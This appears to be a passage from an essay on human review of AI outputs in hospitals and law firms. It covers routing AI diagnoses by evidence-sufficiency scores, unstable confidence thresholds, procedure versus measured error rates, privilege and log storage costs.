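Reviewers could check more carefully if they had fewer outputs to check. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a way for hospitals to accept some AI diagnoses automatically and send the rest to clinicians. After a small model finishes a consultation, the software hides the model's reasoning and diagnosis. It then asks the same model to rate, on a five-level scale, whether the history, examination, laboratory results and scans are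 sufficient to support any diagnosis. The software corrects the probabilities of the five levels for the model's preference for some levels when it receives no evidence, then converts them into a score. The highest-scoring half of cases skip review.

The model correctly diagnosed 84% of 551 benchmark cases of common acute illnesses. In the half that skipped review, it was right 98.9% of the time and made only three of its 88 wrong diagnoses. The model's stated confidence was less useful for setting a threshold, because it was 0.95 or 1.0 in more than 60% of cases.

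The other 85 wrong diagnoses went to clinicians, who might not catch them all. If they caught only a third, they would miss about 57. But the sorting would raise the share of wrong diagnoses in their queue from 16% to about 31%, and if Becker's results apply here, more frequent errors could make the clinicians more vigilant.

A hospital using this method would first test it on local cases. The hospital could accept diagnoses automatically only if the lower confidence limit for their accuracy was at least 95%. Otherwise, it could run each consultation five times and use the consensus, or send every case to clinicians. On a set of cases from many specialties, the model was right only 48% of the time, so the method sent them all to clinicians. Repeated runs did not help when important evidence was missing, because the model kept making the same mistake.

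A review threshold that works with one setup may fail with another. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable configurations of instructions and output format. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers in one configuration and 41.0% in another. This was partly because, when the model wrote out its reasoning first, the software could take the score from a word before the final answer. An assessor who is told that low-confidence outputs go to a person therefore needs to know how many do, and how many of the rest are wrong.

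Agreement between configurations is not a safe substitute for review. On 191 questions, all eight configurations chose the same topic as each other but a different one from the human coders.

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, recommend frequent automatic screening, with people reviewing flagged cases. They also recommend combining results from tasks that use the same ability. For example, a hospital might find only a few missing facts in its discharge summaries, visit notes or patient instructions alone, and see the pattern only when it counts them together. The screening models need testing too, and very high-risk uses will probably still need human oversight and monitoring specific to each task.

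The clinic can route the ibuprofen reply without a confidence score by sending a nurse every draft that mentions a medicine and every question from a patient who takes warfarin. Some of these messages would be harmless, but an assessor could check from the log that the clinic followed the rule.

### Does procedure take the place of evidence?

Williams argues that legal institutions make a category error by requiring procedures in place of evidence they need but cannot find about how reliable AI tools are. He identifies six such substitutes in New York's rules, bar reports and training materials: written policies, private pilots, human review, specialists, local measurement and training. A firm can prove that it has a policy or held a training session, but a lawyer cannot learn from either how often her tool misstates a ruling. Specialists cannot tell her either if nobody has measured it.

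Reliability testing also falls to people poorly placed to do it. New York guidance directs legal aid organisations to establish error rates themselves, and in a 2024 case, *Matter of Weber*, a judge improvised reliability tests while deciding a dispute. Results from one office rarely reach another, and they go out of date when the vendor changes the model.

Williams wants computing researchers to measure how often tools fail at each legal task, with separate rates for different kinds of error. They would maintain public tests with agreed answers and build test software that a firm could run on its own confidential files. Each result would include the tool's version, the jurisdiction and the kind of document, and users could set a stricter error limit for a filed brief than for an exploratory memo. He bases the proposal on technology-assisted review, whose methods lawyers and computing researchers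 developed together. He acknowledges that agreed answers are expensive to produce and often open to dispute, and that few public tests will resemble a lawyer's actual case.

The main argument for relying on procedure is that it assigns responsibility, which an error rate cannot do. If a brief cites an invented case, the court needs to know whom to sanction, and a finding that the tool invents 3% of its citations doesn't identify that person. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) is an extreme example of this approach. Under it, a state employee should be able to say "I am responsible for this" before releasing AI output. For many uses, sending or signing the document satisfies the requirement for human review, and a review log is optional.

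Williams accepts that a signature makes the lawyer accountable whatever the tool produced, but argues that it doesn't show she was right to rely on the tool. Accountability also gives her a reason to check, though mainly for errors she knows how to find. Fear of sanctions will make her look up nine citations, for example, but it will do less to help her find a precedent that she doesn't know of and the tool left out.

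Williams is persuasive about tools but too dismissive of local measurement. A tool's rate of misdescribing rulings depends mostly on the tool and the task, so thousands of firms could use one good shared test. But no public test can measure how often a firm's lawyers notice the errors, because that depends on their workload, skill and habits. In the expression *e*(1 − *d*), researchers could estimate the error rate *e* for everyone, but each organisation has to measure its own catch rate *d*. Procedure is also useful evidence about individual documents. Lebovits concludes that draft histories, metadata and prompt logs are the only evidence courts have for now.

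### Confidentiality, privilege and cost

A detailed process record contains sensitive information about the patient and about the nurse's behaviour. Noori and colleagues recommend restricting access and, where possible, storing references to clinical data instead of copies. A reference to the medication list is useful only if the clinic can later retrieve the list as it stood at 09:14. The clinic also has to decide what managers may do with the timings. Ranking nurses by speed will discourage the careful checking that the log is meant to document.

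Lawyers also face the problem of privilege, the right to withhold certain confidential communications and case preparation. A prompt may reveal what a lawyer considers her weakest argument, and the conditional protection recognised in *Assini* may not always keep it from her opponent. But if she deletes her prompts, she may be unable to explain how an invented case entered the brief. Williams notes that a court deciding on sanctions may need to reconstruct the prompt, the documents and the version of the tool. One compromise is a separate verification sheet that lists each case, the passage she read, the time and the hash of the filed version. She could show the judge the sheet without volunteering her prompts, though the court might not let her withhold them.

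Storage costs rise quickly. In New York, a model that predicts missed appointments generated more than 2.9 million MedLog records in 244 days, or about 12,000 a day. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping a compact record of every use and collecting full details only for a sample, for risky cases, or for a period after a major update. A clinic could then delete the full details sooner than the compact records. A reply that harms a patient may fall outside the sample, so the compact record should at least include the model version, the sources retrieved, who approved the reply, and a hash of the text sent.

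A seeded-error test needs much less data. At 90 seconds per draft, reviewing 60 drafts with planted errors would take an hour and a half of nursing time, and the 60 correct drafts mixed in would take the same again. The pharmacist would probably need longer than the total review time to prepare realistic errors.
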